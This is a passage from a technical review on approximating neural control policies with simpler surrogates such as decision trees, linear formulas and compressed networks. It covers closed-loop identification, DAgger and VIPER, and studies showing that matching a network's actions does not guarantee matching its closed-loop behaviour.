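They also looked for compounding error directly, on a task that involves screwing a leg into a table. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy that copied the memoryless expert did best with chunks of four actions, which suggests that its own errors were building up. From 200 demonstrations upward, neither more data nor three rounds of human-chosen corrections made much difference to the best chunk length. Giving the policy 16 or 20 frames of history did change it, and the best policies then observed before every action or every second one.

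Zhang and colleagues reported a case where chunking helped even though the expert had no memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this happened either because there were too few demonstrations or because the expert succeeded only about 70 percent of the time. Keeping only an expert's successful runs can make its actions depend on things the policy cannot see. The disagreement has not been resolved.

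Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, removed the shortage of data by generating an endless stream of demonstrations from scripted experts designed to move like people. On two tasks, policies that observed before every action still failed almost completely, while policies with chunks of 25 actions did well. They then tried a policy that chose a new action at every step, but from an observation 0 to 9 steps old. It did nearly as well as chunking, although it had as many opportunities to make errors as the policies that failed. Park and Levine conclude that compounding error may not fully explain the failures.

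*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) reports a similar success with delayed observations but attributes it to reduced compounding error, because the policy's latest mistakes are not yet in its input. Delay changes both what the policy can infer about the expert and how soon its mistakes reach its input, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. Another of Park and Levine's tests is more informative. When their scripted expert made a fresh plan at every step, and so had nothing to remember, the advantage of chunking shrank but did not disappear, which suggests that both causes contribute.

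When a surrogate's behavior departs from the original network's, the likely cause depends on what information the original has. If the original is memoryless and the surrogate receives the same observations, the surrogate isn't missing any information, and growing errors remain the most likely cause. If the original uses memory or sensor data that the surrogate lacks, part of the action error comes from that missing information, and further fitting to the same inputs won't remove it.

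Park and Levine also trained policies whose inputs contained the same information on different scales. The policies' errors on recordings were almost indistinguishable, but their success rates differed widely. On one task, Park and Levine also measured the action error on states that each policy reached by itself, and this tracked success better than error on recordings did. Xia and colleagues used the same quantity in their polynomial bound.

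### Loops that amplify every difference

In some loops, no surrogate can predict the trajectory for long, however good it is. For example, suppose the policy on the doubling plant has only two actions, −1 when the state is positive and +1 otherwise. A state that starts between −1 and 1 stays in that range. But two nearby states with the same sign are twice as far apart after one step, so no ρ below 1 exists. Mathematicians call such a loop *chaotic*.

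If a surrogate switches at the same place but pushes with a strength of 0.999, the gap between its path and the original's roughly doubles at every step, and after about ten steps the two positions are unrelated. A surrogate a thousand times more accurate would delay this by only ten steps. But over a long run from almost any start, the original spends its time evenly across the range from −1 to 1, with an average distance from zero of 0.5. The surrogate does the same between −0.999 and 0.999, with an average of 0.4995. It therefore predicts the state's long-run distribution almost perfectly, even though it can't predict the state at step 50.

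The right comparison for such a loop is between averages or distributions over many runs, because a step-by-step comparison would make an excellent surrogate look worthless. However, a surrogate can agree with the original almost everywhere and still get these statistics wrong. A second surrogate pushes with full strength but switches at x = 0.01 instead of 0, so it agrees with the original in 99.5 percent of the range. Whenever the state lands between 0 and 0.01, this surrogate pushes the wrong way, the state passes 1, and no later action can bring it back. That happens after about 200 steps on average. In roughly 60 percent of runs, it doesn't happen in the first 100 steps, and the surrogate's statistics up to then would show no sign of the fault.

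## Which data determine a faithful surrogate?

Take a plant with two state variables. One of them, p, fades by itself, and the other, q, grows unless the policy acts on it:

p(t+1) = 0.9p(t)  and  q(t+1) = 1.2q(t) + u(t).

The network's policy is u = −0.7q, which halves q at every step. If every recording starts at q = 0, q stays there and the policy outputs zero, so a surrogate that always outputs zero fits the recordings perfectly. If a disturbance later moves q to 0.01, the network brings it back almost at once, but with the surrogate in control, q grows to 0.38 in 20 steps.

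Longer recordings of the same kind wouldn't help. To fit u = ap + bq by least squares, we solve two equations whose coefficients are the sums of p², pq and q² over the recording. When q is always zero, the second equation becomes 0 = 0, and b can take any value. Recordings have enough *excitation* when the equations have only one solution. This requires the policy's inputs to vary, and not all in fixed proportion to one another.

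Very small variation in q is enough in principle, but then the log has to be precise. If the log rounds actions to the nearest 0.01, the do-nothing surrogate still fits perfectly as long as q stays within 0.007 of zero. If the logged actions instead contain random errors of about 0.01, and q varies by about 0.001, the standard error of b is 0.01/(0.001√N) for N samples, which is 1 for 100 samples and 0.1 for 10,000. The plant is stable for any b between −2.2 and −0.2, so 10,000 samples would probably be enough and 100 would not.

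Data also fail to determine the policy when its inputs vary widely but always together. When the policy u(t) = −1.5x(t) controls the doubling plant without disturbances, each state is half the one before. The law u(t) = −0.75x(t−1), which uses only the previous observation, therefore matches every recorded action exactly. If this law controls the plant instead, x(t+1) = 2x(t) − 0.75x(t−1), and after even a slight disturbance the deviation grows by 50 percent per step.

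### Identifying one half of a loop

Control engineers have long studied the reverse problem, *closed-loop identification*, in which they fit a model of the plant while a controller runs it. They often can't remove the controller, because the plant is unstable or unsafe without it. The lecture notes *Identification of Closed Loop Systems* (2005) point out that control and identification conflict, because good control keeps the signals small while identification needs them to vary a lot.

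Suppose an engineer wants to fit x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t) to the doubling plant while u = −1.5x controls it. The engineer can learn only that a − 1.5b = 0.5 from the recordings. The true values, a = 2 and b = 1, fit this equation, but so do a = 0.5 and b = 0, or a = 5 and b = 3. The lecture notes give two fixes. The engineer can switch to a second controller for part of the experiment. With u = −1.2x, the data give a second equation, a − 1.2b = 0.8, and only the true values satisfy both. Or the engineer can add an external signal that doesn't depend on the state.

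For a surrogate, the policy is now the unknown half of the loop, and the plant links the policy's inputs to one another. The counterpart of switching controllers is to record the network on two slightly different plants, such as a cart with a lighter and a heavier pole. In the last example, also recording the network with the motor at 80 percent strength would be enough. Each state would then be 0.8 times the one before, and −0.75x(t−1) would no longer match the network's actions.

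The counterpart of the external signal is a push on the plant. Zhang and colleagues push it through the motors by adding random noise to the expert's actions. They record each action without the noise, so the noise moves the state without corrupting the data. The spread of states is approximately the noise variance times the controllability Gramian of the expert's loop.

This noise doesn't excite every direction. In the two-state plant, it moves q but never p. Zhang and colleagues prove that copying the expert doesn't require excitation in both, although classical identification would. A surrogate's own errors also enter through the actions, so they can't push the plant anywhere the noise can't. A gust of wind could, so a surrogate that must predict the response to gusts needs recordings that include them.

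Noise causes a problem when the plant or the policy is nonlinear, because noisy runs then drift away from clean ones on average. Zhang and colleagues construct two policies that one clean run is enough to distinguish, but that any reasonable number of noisy runs probably would not be. They therefore keep some recordings free of noise. Noise can also cause difficulty when the expert has memory. Zeng and colleagues added noise to a scripted expert that followed a hidden plan, and found that this raised success rates in only some settings. They caution that the noise also disturbs the movements that a policy could otherwise use to infer the plan.

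### When action noise hides the policy

It matters a great deal whether the recorded action includes the noise. Write G for the plant, K for the policy, v for disturbances that reach the observation y through the plant, and n for noise that is part of the recorded action u. Then

y = Gu + v  and  u = Ky + n.

Solving the two equations and dividing gives

u/y = (Kv + n)/(v + Gn).

With only plant disturbances, the ratio is K, the correct value. With only action noise, the ratio is 1/G, the inverse of the plant, which contains no information about the policy. With both, an estimate from averaged data is a weighted mean of K and 1/G, and the weight on 1/G grows with the action noise.

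Without disturbances, the doubling plant follows x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), so u(t) = x(t+1) − 2x(t) whatever the policy is. A fitting program that can use the next state will find this inverse of the plant, which fits the data perfectly.

A program that uses only the current state avoids the worst of this. If the noise is independent from step to step, it can't have affected the current state yet, and the fitted program is u = −1.5x, which is correct. But if the noise changes slowly, earlier noise has already moved the state and is correlated with the current noise, which biases the fit. With a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next, the fitted program is u = −1.03x, and its loop factor is about 0.97, compared with the network's 0.5. As the noise gets slower, the estimate approaches u = −x, which holds this plant at a constant state. Independent pushes on the plant with ten times the variance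 of the noise would bring the estimate back to u = −1.40x.

Some training methods use slowly varying noise for exploration, but I suspect a more common cause is an input that the network receives and the surrogate does not, such as a second sensor. In the fit, that input's effect on the actions resembles slow noise.

Logging the network's output before the noise is added solves the problem of ordinary action noise. The noise then acts as a disturbance to the plant, and the ratio is K again.

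Researchers who study human balance cannot access the clean output. In their loop, the body is the plant and the nervous system is the policy. They usually perturb the person. *Identification of the Unstable Human Postural Control System* uses moving visual scenes to identify the body and mechanical pushes to identify the neural controller, in line with the formula above. In *Identifying human postural dynamics and control from unperturbed balance*, Lee, Zhang and Hogan (2021) propose a way to attempt identification without perturbations, which had seemed inadequate because nobody can measure the body's internal noise directly.

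In simulations of a body that balances with both ankles and hips, *Identification of the contribution of the ankle and hip joints* found that a single perturbation gave biased estimates of the controller, however low the noise was. Two independent perturbations identified it reliably. Anyone fitting a surrogate to a network that controls several joints faces the same problem if they have only its logs.

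### Direct, indirect and joint identification

Engineers have three standard ways to identify a plant in a closed loop, and each has a counterpart for policies:

| Method | To find the plant | To find the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Fit observations to actions and ignore the controller | Fit actions to observations and ignore the plant |
| Indirect | Identify the loop's response to a known external signal, then solve for the plant using the known controller | Identify the same response, then solve for the policy using the known plant |
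| Joint | Treat actions and observations as two outputs of one system, and divide the observation response by the action response | Do the same, but divide the action response by the observation response |

Behavior cloning is the direct method. A constant push of 0.1 on the doubling plant illustrates the joint and indirect methods. Under u = −1.5x, the state settles at 0.2 and the action at −0.3. The joint method divides −0.3 by 0.2 and gets −1.5 without a model of the plant. The indirect method uses only the push, the state and the plant's equation. If u = kx, a steady state requires 0.2 = 2(0.2) + 0.2k + 0.1, so k is again −1.5.

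The indirect method is therefore useful when the log contains a machine's motion but not its actions. Its drawback, as Pelckmans (2010) notes for the classical version, is that it requires knowing the external signal and the other half of the loop. If an engineer thinks the plant multiplies deviations by 1.9 when the true factor is 2, the method gives −1.4, so the whole error in the plant model passes into the surrogate.

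The indirect method can also fail less visibly. *Closed-loop identification with an unstable or nonminimum phase controller* (Codrons, Anderson and Gevers, 2002) proves that some versions of the method always return a plant model that the existing controller fails to stabilize, even though it stabilizes the real plant. This happens, for example, when the controller is unstable on its own. When the method is used to identify the policy instead of the plant, the same failure can occur if the plant is unstable on its own, which is the usual reason for having a policy.

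On the doubling plant, suppose an engineer adds a known signal to the measurement and identifies how the measurement responds. The true response contains a factor that exactly cancels the plant's doubling. If the estimate puts that factor at 2.02 instead of 2, and the rest is right, solving for the policy gives

u(t) = 2.02u(t−1) − 1.52x(t) + 3.04x(t−1).

At every frequency, this law's response is within 0.7 percent of the network's, but when the law runs the plant, a deviation doubles at every step. The law has an unstable mode that the network lacks, and the classical theorem on controller reduction assumes there is no such mismatch. The engineer should have perturbed the plant's input instead and identified how the state responds. That estimate is the response of the surrogate's own loop, so if the estimate is stable, the loop is too. The direct method avoids this pitfall but doesn't guarantee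 a stable loop, and Codrons and colleagues advise checking stability after the fit.

### A bad model that is good enough

The methods described so far try to recover the policy itself. When a surrogate is too simple to match the network everywhere, someone has to choose where it should be accurate. Engineers faced the same choice when they fitted simple models to complicated plants.

*Identification for Control* (Gevers, 2005) uses an example adapted from the control theorist Robert Skelton to show that whether a model is good depends on the controller. The true plant is 1/(s+1) and the model is 1/s. Under a constant input of 1, the plant's output settles at 1, while the model's output rises forever and reaches 10 after ten seconds, so the model is a poor description of the plant by itself. With feedback of gain K, the two closed loops become K/(s+1+K) and K/(s+K). With K = 100 and a target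 of 1, the plant settles at 0.990 and the model at 1, both within a few hundredths of a second. With K = 0.1 and the same target, the plant settles at 0.09 and the model at 1.

A surrogate's action errors alone do not determine how it will behave under feedback. On the plant 1/(s+1), a surrogate with a gain of 200 commands twice the action of an original with a gain of 100 for the same tracking error. Yet the output settles at 0.995 instead of 0.990, and the two outputs differ noticeably only in the first few hundredths of a second. For the policy u = −1.05x on the doubling plant, an action error of 7 percent was enough to destabilize the loop.

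Gevers concludes that a model is good for designing a controller if the designed controller behaves similarly on the model and on the real plant. This definition is circular in practice, since the controller doesn't exist until the model does. Engineers therefore began to repeat a cycle in which they fit a model, design a controller for it, run that controller on the plant, and fit a new model to the new recordings. The method spread quickly in the process industry, where engineers had never liked switching off their controllers for experiments.

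Closed-loop data appear to help even when the model can represent the plant exactly, so that only noise causes errors. *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance* (Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne, 1996) studies this case. For the design methods it considers, an engineer with enough data gets a better controller by using part of it to design a first controller and collecting the rest with that controller running. For some design goals, the best controller to run during data collection is the ideal controller that the engineer is trying to find.

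### Why the alternation may never settle

Gevers warns that the alternation need not converge. For example, suppose a propeller's thrust is the square of its speed, in suitable units, but an engineer who wants a thrust of 1 assumes that thrust is proportional to speed. A test at speed 2 gives a thrust of 4, so the engineer fits the model thrust = 2 × speed and chooses speed 0.5. That gives a thrust of 0.25, so the new model is thrust = 0.5 × speed, and the engineer goes back to speed 2. Each model fits its own data exactly, but the procedure cycles forever without reaching the correct speed of 1. If thrust grew with the cube of speed, the guesses would get worse each time.

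Each model is accurate only under the conditions in which the previous controller operated, and each new controller moves the plant away from those conditions. No single quantity improves both when the model is fitted and when the controller is updated, so the process is not guaranteed to converge.

Keeping the old data helps. If the engineer refits the line to all tests so far, the speed is 0.52 on the third test, 0.75 on the twelfth and 0.91 on the twenty-second, and it continues toward 1. Ross and Bagnell (2012) turn this idea into a general method in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In every round, half of the new data comes from running the current controller and half from a fixed source, such as an expert's demonstrations. The model is then refit to all the data collected so far.

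They also explain why a single batch of data is risky. The model may underestimate the cost of states with few samples in the batch, and a controller designed to minimize cost then steers toward those states. With their method, at least one controller in the sequence, though not necessarily the last, is good if the fixed source covers the states that a good controller visits and some single model fits all the pooled data well.

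### DAgger: ask the network again

Ross and Bagnell adapted their method from *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, developed for copying an expert. Applied to a network and its surrogate, it works like this:

1. Run the network, record the states and its actions, and fit a first surrogate.
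2. Let the surrogate run the plant and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the network what it would do in each of those states.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data and fit a new surrogate.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the surrogate that does best in validation.

This is simpler than the engineers' alternation because the fitted surrogate is already a controller and needs no separate design step. In step 2, the network can also choose some of the actions, which keeps a poor early surrogate from visiting states that become irrelevant as the surrogate improves. Ross and colleagues found that using the network only in the first round often works best. But on a simulated humanoid, Zhang and colleagues found that poor early rollouts could hinder DAgger, while plain noise injection worked reliably.

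DAgger's guarantee covers the surrogate's error on the states the surrogate itself reaches, which is the error that matters for predicting its trajectory. With enough rounds, at least one of the trained surrogates has an error on its own states not much larger than the error of the best single surrogate on all the pooled data. If surrogates are limited to ten-leaf trees and even the best one fits that data poorly, DAgger may still produce only poor trees.

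In the two-state example, DAgger would not find the fault on its own. The do-nothing surrogate also keeps q at zero when it runs the plant, so the second round produces the same data as the first. But if a disturbance of 0.01 is added, the surrogate lets it grow to 0.38, where the network outputs an action of −0.27, and the next fit finds b = −0.7. Running the surrogate is useful because its faults enlarge the deviations that reveal them.

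### VIPER: weight states by what a mistake costs

DAgger treats all wrong actions alike. *VIPER*, the method that Bastani and colleagues used to extract their trees, also asks how much a wrong action would cost. It relies on the network's *Q-function*, Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward after taking action a in state s and following the network from then on. The weight of a state is

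Q(s, network's action) − Q(s, worst action).

VIPER follows DAgger's steps, but before each fit it draws a new sample from the pooled data, choosing each state with probability proportional to its weight. The tree, fitted with a standard program, is therefore trained mostly on states where a mistake would greatly reduce future reward. For a perfect score in the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes and DAgger one of 7,967.

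Bastani and colleagues use a corridor example to show why the weights help. A policy starts in the middle, with a reward of, say, 299.5 at the right end and a reward of 300 behind a side door near the left end. The network walks left and takes the door. One surrogate always goes left, so it agrees with the network everywhere except at the door, walks past it and earns nothing. Another always goes right, so it disagrees with the network at almost every step but earns 299.5. The first surrogate takes fewer wrong actions, but the second does better when each wrong action is weighted by the reward it loses.

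The second surrogate is the better policy, but it predicts the network's behavior poorly because it walks in the opposite direction. The surrogate that always goes left predicts the path correctly up to the door and gets only the outcome wrong.

The same thing can happen in less contrived tasks. Suppose a wrong action reduces reward by 0.01 in nine-tenths of the states and by 10 in the rest. After weighting, about 99 percent of the sample comes from the high-loss states. A small tree can then be wrong in all the low-loss states, matching only 10 percent of the network's actions, and lose only 0.009 per step on average. Similarly, a cart-pole network might consistently drift to the left when the pole is nearly upright. If the drift doesn't reduce reward, VIPER's weighting does not favor copying it, and a tree without the drift would be of little use for predicting when the cart will reach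 the end of a shorter track.

For networks that output action probabilities and have no Q-function, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability instead. With two actions, a state gets a weight of 4.6 if the network gives one action a probability of 99 percent, and 0.2 if the higher probability is 55 percent. These weights measure the network's confidence, which doesn't necessarily reflect how much harm a mistake would do.

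In *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) argue that VIPER can make the tree less faithful to the network because it trains the tree on states the tree reaches, some of which the network may never encounter. Their method, Dpic, uses only recordings of the network's behavior. It scores every action by its *advantage*, A(s, a), the expected gain or loss from taking that action once instead of following the network. Because it scores every action, Dpic can distinguish a slightly wrong action from a disastrous one, whereas VIPER's weight depends only on the worst action.

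Whether the objection holds depends on what the surrogate has to predict. For the network's next action on its own path, states that only the tree reaches waste some of a small tree's leaves. For a trajectory with the tree in control, they are the states that matter. Dpic's formula also assumes that the tree and the network visit similar states, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is reasonable only for large trees. For small ones they minimize

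−A(s, a) + α × (1 if a differs from the network's action, otherwise 0),

summed over the recording. A small α favors reward, and a large one makes the method almost the same as behavior cloning. Anyone who reports a surrogate from such a method should also report α, because it sets how much fidelity the fit gives up for performance.

None of these weights measures how far a wrong action moves the machine. A weight that did, perhaps using small test pulses like Seo's, would suit trajectory prediction better than one based on reward.

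### A walking robot as four short formulas

Sometimes a policy network and the machine it controls are simpler together than either is alone. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Model-based Safety and Model-free Reinforcement Learning through System Identification*, studied Cassie, a person-sized two-legged robot with 20 degrees of freedom. Its neural-network policy receives four commands: forward speed, sideways speed, walking height and turning rate. The researchers identified a model of the whole loop, from each command to the robot's measured response, instead of simplifying the network.

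They collected the data in a detailed simulator that the network had not trained in, because random commands could damage the real robot. For each command they used 200 seconds of random steps, 200 seconds of random ramps and 100 seconds of a sine wave whose frequency rose from 0 to 1 Hz. This is deliberate excitation, and ordinary walking would have provided much less of it. A linear model of order three was enough for each command. For forward speed, the model is

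Y(s) = (0.4694s² + 6.089s + 8.697)/(s³ + 6.432s² + 11.03s + 8.274) × U(s),

where U is the commanded speed and Y the measured one. Setting s to zero gives the steady response, so a constant command of 1 meter per second produces about 1.05. The same calculation for sideways speed gives only 0.61. All four models are stable, although the fitting procedure was free to choose unstable ones.

The fit was 80 percent for forward speed, 56 for sideways speed, 86 for height and 66 for turning. A fit of 80 percent means the typical error is a fifth of the signal's typical variation. Much of the sideways and turning error came from the sway of each step, and after Li and colleagues filtered it out, those fits rose to 83 and 82 percent. These fits are less impressive than they look, because each prediction covers only the next five measurements, or 2.5 milliseconds at 2,000 measurements per second.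 That is much closer to one-step-ahead prediction than to a free run.

All the models except the one for height broke down when commands changed faster than about 0.6 Hz. Cassie takes 1.25 steps per second with each foot, and Li and colleagues suggest that the policy can't change its speed or direction in less than a full stride. They also tested whether the commands act independently, by fitting a model with one command varying and testing it with two. The sideways model kept a fit of about 80 percent when height or turning also varied, but its fit fell to 46 percent when forward speed varied, or to 69 percent when commands stayed below the frequency limit. The corresponding drop for the height model was from 83 to 48 percent, or to 54 percent below the limit. They call the system decoupled at low frequencies, which seems too strong for forward speed.

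The linear behavior also depended on training. Of four policies compared, the linear fit was worst for one that was partway through training, but it was good for the same policy after more training.

With the linear model, the planner computed a two-second path around obstacles in 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, at least five times faster than an earlier planner with a nonlinear model. A filter kept the planner's commands to the robot below 0.5 Hz, where the linear model is valid. In five simulated runs through a cluttered space with a low arch, the robot never hit anything. It finished in about 25 seconds, compared with 50 for the earlier system, though that system also used a different walking controller. Because the linear model isn't exact, Li and colleagues added a safety buffer around each obstacle, and they leave a formal guarantee to future work.

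A model of the whole loop works well for a planner, which needs only the response to commands. But if Cassie had to carry a heavy load, someone would have to repeat the 500-second experiments, because the four formulas describe the network and the legs together.

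## Do surrogates that match actions also behave alike?

Most of the failures described so far came from small invented plants or from worst cases in theorems. They show that a surrogate with small action errors can behave differently from the original policy, but not how often this happens. Finding out requires measuring both action agreement and closed-loop behavior for the same surrogate. Few researchers have done this, and the most detailed study uses smaller networks as surrogates, not trees or formulas.

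### A driving network made twelve times smaller

In *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) started with a network that drives a small simulated car through a model town. Separate programs reduce each camera frame to 29 numbers, such as the car's offset from the lane center, the distance to the stop line and the network's own previous commands. The network has 73,986 parameters and turns these numbers into a speed and a turning rate. It performs five driving tasks: a small loop, a large loop, and the large loop with crossing pedestrians, with a stop sign, or with both. At the stop sign, the car has to stop, wait and then drive on.

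They compressed this network with three standard techniques. *Pruning* deletes the hidden units with the weakest connections, and here it cut each hidden layer from 256 units to 64, leaving 6,210 parameters. *Distillation* then trains the small network to reproduce the original's actions on a set of recorded inputs. *Quantization* stores numbers with fewer bits, here 16 or 8 instead of 32. An engineer can convert a finished network to 8 bits directly, or keep training it with simulated rounding so the weights adapt.

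The original and the combinations they tried make ten versions. Each version drove each task eight times, using the same eight random seeds, for 400 runs in total. To pass a task, a version had to stay within limits on collisions, lane departures, missed stops and so on, and could not do much worse than the original on the same seeds. Irfan and colleagues set all the limits before they had any results.

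| Version | Three tasks without a stop sign | Two tasks with a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Original | reference | reference |
| Original, converted to 8 bits | passes | passes |
| Pruned | fails | fails |
| Pruned, converted to 8 bits | fails | fails |
| Pruned, distilled on the hardest task only | fails | passes |
| Pruned, distilled on the hardest task only, 8 bits with further training | fails | passes |
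| Pruned, distilled on all five tasks | passes | passes |
| Pruned, distilled on all five tasks, converted to 16 bits | passes | passes |
| Pruned, distilled on all five tasks, converted to 8 bits | passes | fails: the car stops and never drives on |
| Pruned, distilled on all five tasks, 8 bits with further training | passes | fails: the car drives through the stop line |

Nobody could understand 6,210 weights by reading them, so none of these versions explains the larger policy. They are still simpler surrogates for it, and they can fail in the same ways as a tree.

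Pruning alone hurt performance the most. Of the three tasks without a stop sign, the pruned network finished three of eight runs on two and none on the third. On the task with only a stop sign, it ran the stop line every time.

Distillation restored only the tasks that its recordings covered. Both distilled networks started from the same pruned network and were trained in the same way against the same original, so only the recorded inputs differed. When those came from the hardest task, which has pedestrians and a stop sign, the distilled network completed every run of both stop-sign tasks and no run of the other three. It failed even the third task, which has the same large loop and pedestrians as the hardest one and lacks only the stop sign. Several of the 29 inputs describe the stop sign, and without one they probably took values that were rare in the recordings. With 62,176 recorded inputs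 from all five tasks, the same procedure produced a network that passed all five.

The two 8-bit versions of that network failed the stop-sign tasks in opposite ways. The directly converted version stopped correctly, about 0.2 meters before the line, but then commanded a speed of exactly zero until time ran out. It completed only three of eight runs on the task with just a stop sign. The version with further training crept over the line at a commanded 0.077 meters per second, about a fifth of the top speed. It violated the stop in four of eight runs on that task and in seven of eight on the task that added pedestrians.

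Irfan and colleagues note that near the stop line the right action switches sharply from driving to waiting and back, so a slight change in the network can have a large effect. Lane following is more forgiving because a small steering error moves the car only slightly, and the next observation includes the offset, so the network can correct it. When the car is stopped and nothing around it changes, the network's 29 inputs, including its previous command of zero, stay the same, and a network without randomness repeats that command forever. This would explain why the freeze lasts but not why it starts, and Irfan and colleagues leave the mechanism open. Eight-bit arithmetic can't be the whole cause, because the 8-bit version distilled only on the hardest task has no recorded failure on either stop-sign task.

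An engineer who relied on action agreement would have rejected the 8-bit version of the full-size network, which passed every task. The engineer would also have preferred the version that drives through stop lines to the one that freezes in front of them, although driving through is more dangerous. Irfan and colleagues conclude that action similarity predicted none of the results, but that goes a bit too far. The network distilled on all five tasks passed every agreement check and every task. For the version that freezes, the correlation between its turning commands and the original's stayed above the threshold on the three tasks it passed and fell below it on the two it failed. Agreement therefore helped predict which tasks that version would fail, but it was misleading for choosing between versions.

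A compressed version can also pass a task without driving like the original. The rule measures which of the original's abilities remain after compression. It doesn't penalize a version for weaknesses the original already had or for driving better, and it doesn't check whether the two cars took the same path.

### Trees and linear models

In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) measured how often readable surrogates chose the same actions as networks that play two Atari games, and how well the surrogates played. They condensed the game screens into 16 numbers and fitted trees, linear regressions and logistic regressions to states near the boundaries between each network's actions, using only 36 states for each Ms. Pac-Man network and 153 for each Road Runner network. In Ms. Pac-Man, one logistic regression chose the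 same action as its network in 82.9 percent of states but played poorly. In Road Runner, one tree matched its network in only 54.7 percent of states but played slightly better than the network.

The two figures come from different games and from networks trained with different algorithms, so they aren't evidence that high agreement tends to go with bad play. They do show that the score can't be inferred from agreement alone. Some features of the games may explain why. Ms. Pac-Man spends much of the game in corridors, where the choice is easy, so a surrogate can agree with the network there and still turn the wrong way at junctions. Road Runner has 18 actions that combine moving, jumping, ducking and firing. Some of them probably have the same effect in many situations, which would lower agreement without affecting play.

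Linear regression was generally the weakest of the three surrogates. It predicts the action's number and rounds down, as if action 6 were halfway between actions 5 and 7.

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, also measured both how often the surrogates matched the original policy's actions and how well they performed when run in its place. The original policy is a neural network that operates a simulated power grid with 14 substations and 20 lines, choosing among 219 switching actions to keep the lines from overloading. They fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves and a forest of 100 much larger trees to imitate it, using only states in which at least one line carried more than 85 percent of its limit. The tree chose the network's most likely action in 78.3 percent of test states, and the forest did so in 63.3 percent. They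 then ran each policy through 100 new episodes of up to three simulated weeks. The network kept the grid running to the end in 37 episodes, and the tree and the forest each did so in 59.

The tree survives three weeks 59 percent of the time and the network 37 percent, so the tree is a better controller but a poor forecast of how often the network survives. Part of the difference may come from randomness. Dmitruka and Freivalds note that the network samples its action from a probability distribution and can pick a bad one, while the tree always chooses the same action in the same state. The agreement score doesn't capture this because it compares the tree with the network's *most likely* action, not the action the network takes. Running the network with its randomness switched off would have shown how much of the improvement was due to the tree.

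The two surrogates seem to behave almost identically. Over 100 episodes, the tree ran for 472,802 steps and the forest for 472,804, compared with 388,372 for the network. Yet the two surrogates' rates of agreement with the network differ by 15 percentage points. The tree's choices also depend mostly on how the substations are connected, while the network's depend mostly on how heavily the lines are loaded. The survival count doesn't measure what happens during an episode. In one episode that the tree completed, it briefly drove a line to more than 120 percent of its limit.

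In *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) found that trees extracted with VIPER explained the network's decisions correctly only about 40 percent of the time on one StarCraft II task, in which two weak units fight a strong one. They attribute this to VIPER's weighting of states by reward, which gives little weight to agreement in states where mistakes lose little reward. Their method instead subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared difference between the tree's and the network's action probabilities. They report improvements in both agreement and performance.

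They also define two policies as equivalent if both produce the same trajectory from the same starting state. It's a good definition, but their consistency score counts matching actions, so it doesn't test whether the trajectories match.

Other studies measure only performance. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, turned ten trained networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves and then pruned the trees. These are the average rewards for five of the tasks before any pruning, with standard deviations:

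| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 ± 0 | 488 ± 59 |
| Swimmer | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| Lunar lander | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 |
| Half-cheetah | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 |
| Two-legged walker | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 |

A large gap in reward means that the behavior differs. The half-cheetah tree gets 56 percent of its network's reward, so it can't be running in the same way. Equal rewards are much weaker evidence that the behavior matches, because different motions can produce the same total. The walker tree's rewards vary far more than its network's, which suggests that the tree walks reasonably well in some runs and falls early in others.

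Pruning didn't lower the reward steadily either. On a version of the lunar lander with continuous actions, the tree's reward was 236.5 with 1,024 leaves, 136.8 with 121 and 206.4 with 32. We can't tell from rewards alone whether the 32-leaf tree lands the way the network does. Ringer and Tokic's best method removes the branches that the policy visits least and checks the reward after each cut, because some rarely visited branches are crucial. An agreement score averaged over visited states gives those branches almost no weight.

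Al-Tamari and Kadour measured both action agreement and behavior for their pole-balancing tree, although they report agreement only as a plot. They added noise to the network's actions during recording so that the data would include recoveries from near-falls. With at most seven tests on any path, the tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 runs, which is as good as the network. But the network holds the pole almost still, while the tree's force jumps between fixed levels and the pole rocks back and forth between two angles. The 100 percent success rate doesn't reflect this difference. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that the constant reversals could wear out real hardware. They put the two angles at about 0.5 radians on either side, which can't be right, since a run ends when the pole tilts by 0.2095 radians.

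### Offline scores for driving planners

People who build driving planners face a similar question on a larger scale, because testing on recordings is cheaper than testing in traffic. An *offline* score measures a planner's output against a recording of an expert driver, either a person or a program, or against the recorded scene. A closed-loop score comes from a simulator in which the planner drives. The expert takes the place of the original policy, but the closed-loop score measures how well the planner drives, not how closely it follows the expert's path. These studies therefore test whether an offline score predicts driving performance, which is easier to predict than a trajectory.

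*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) compares offline metrics with simulated driving performance for 82 variants of one driving network. The variants drove 36 routes averaging 1.5 kilometers, and each earned a *driving score*, which is the share of the route completed multiplied by penalties for infractions. Two offline metrics that had worked in an earlier, simpler test predicted this score poorly. The first sorts actions into three coarse classes and counts how often the network's class differs from that of the rule-based program that drove in the recordings. Its correlation with the driving score was 0.22. The second counts an action as wrong if it differs from the program's by more than 10 percent, and its correlation was 0.56. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in driving score that each metric accounts for, about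 5 and 31 percent.

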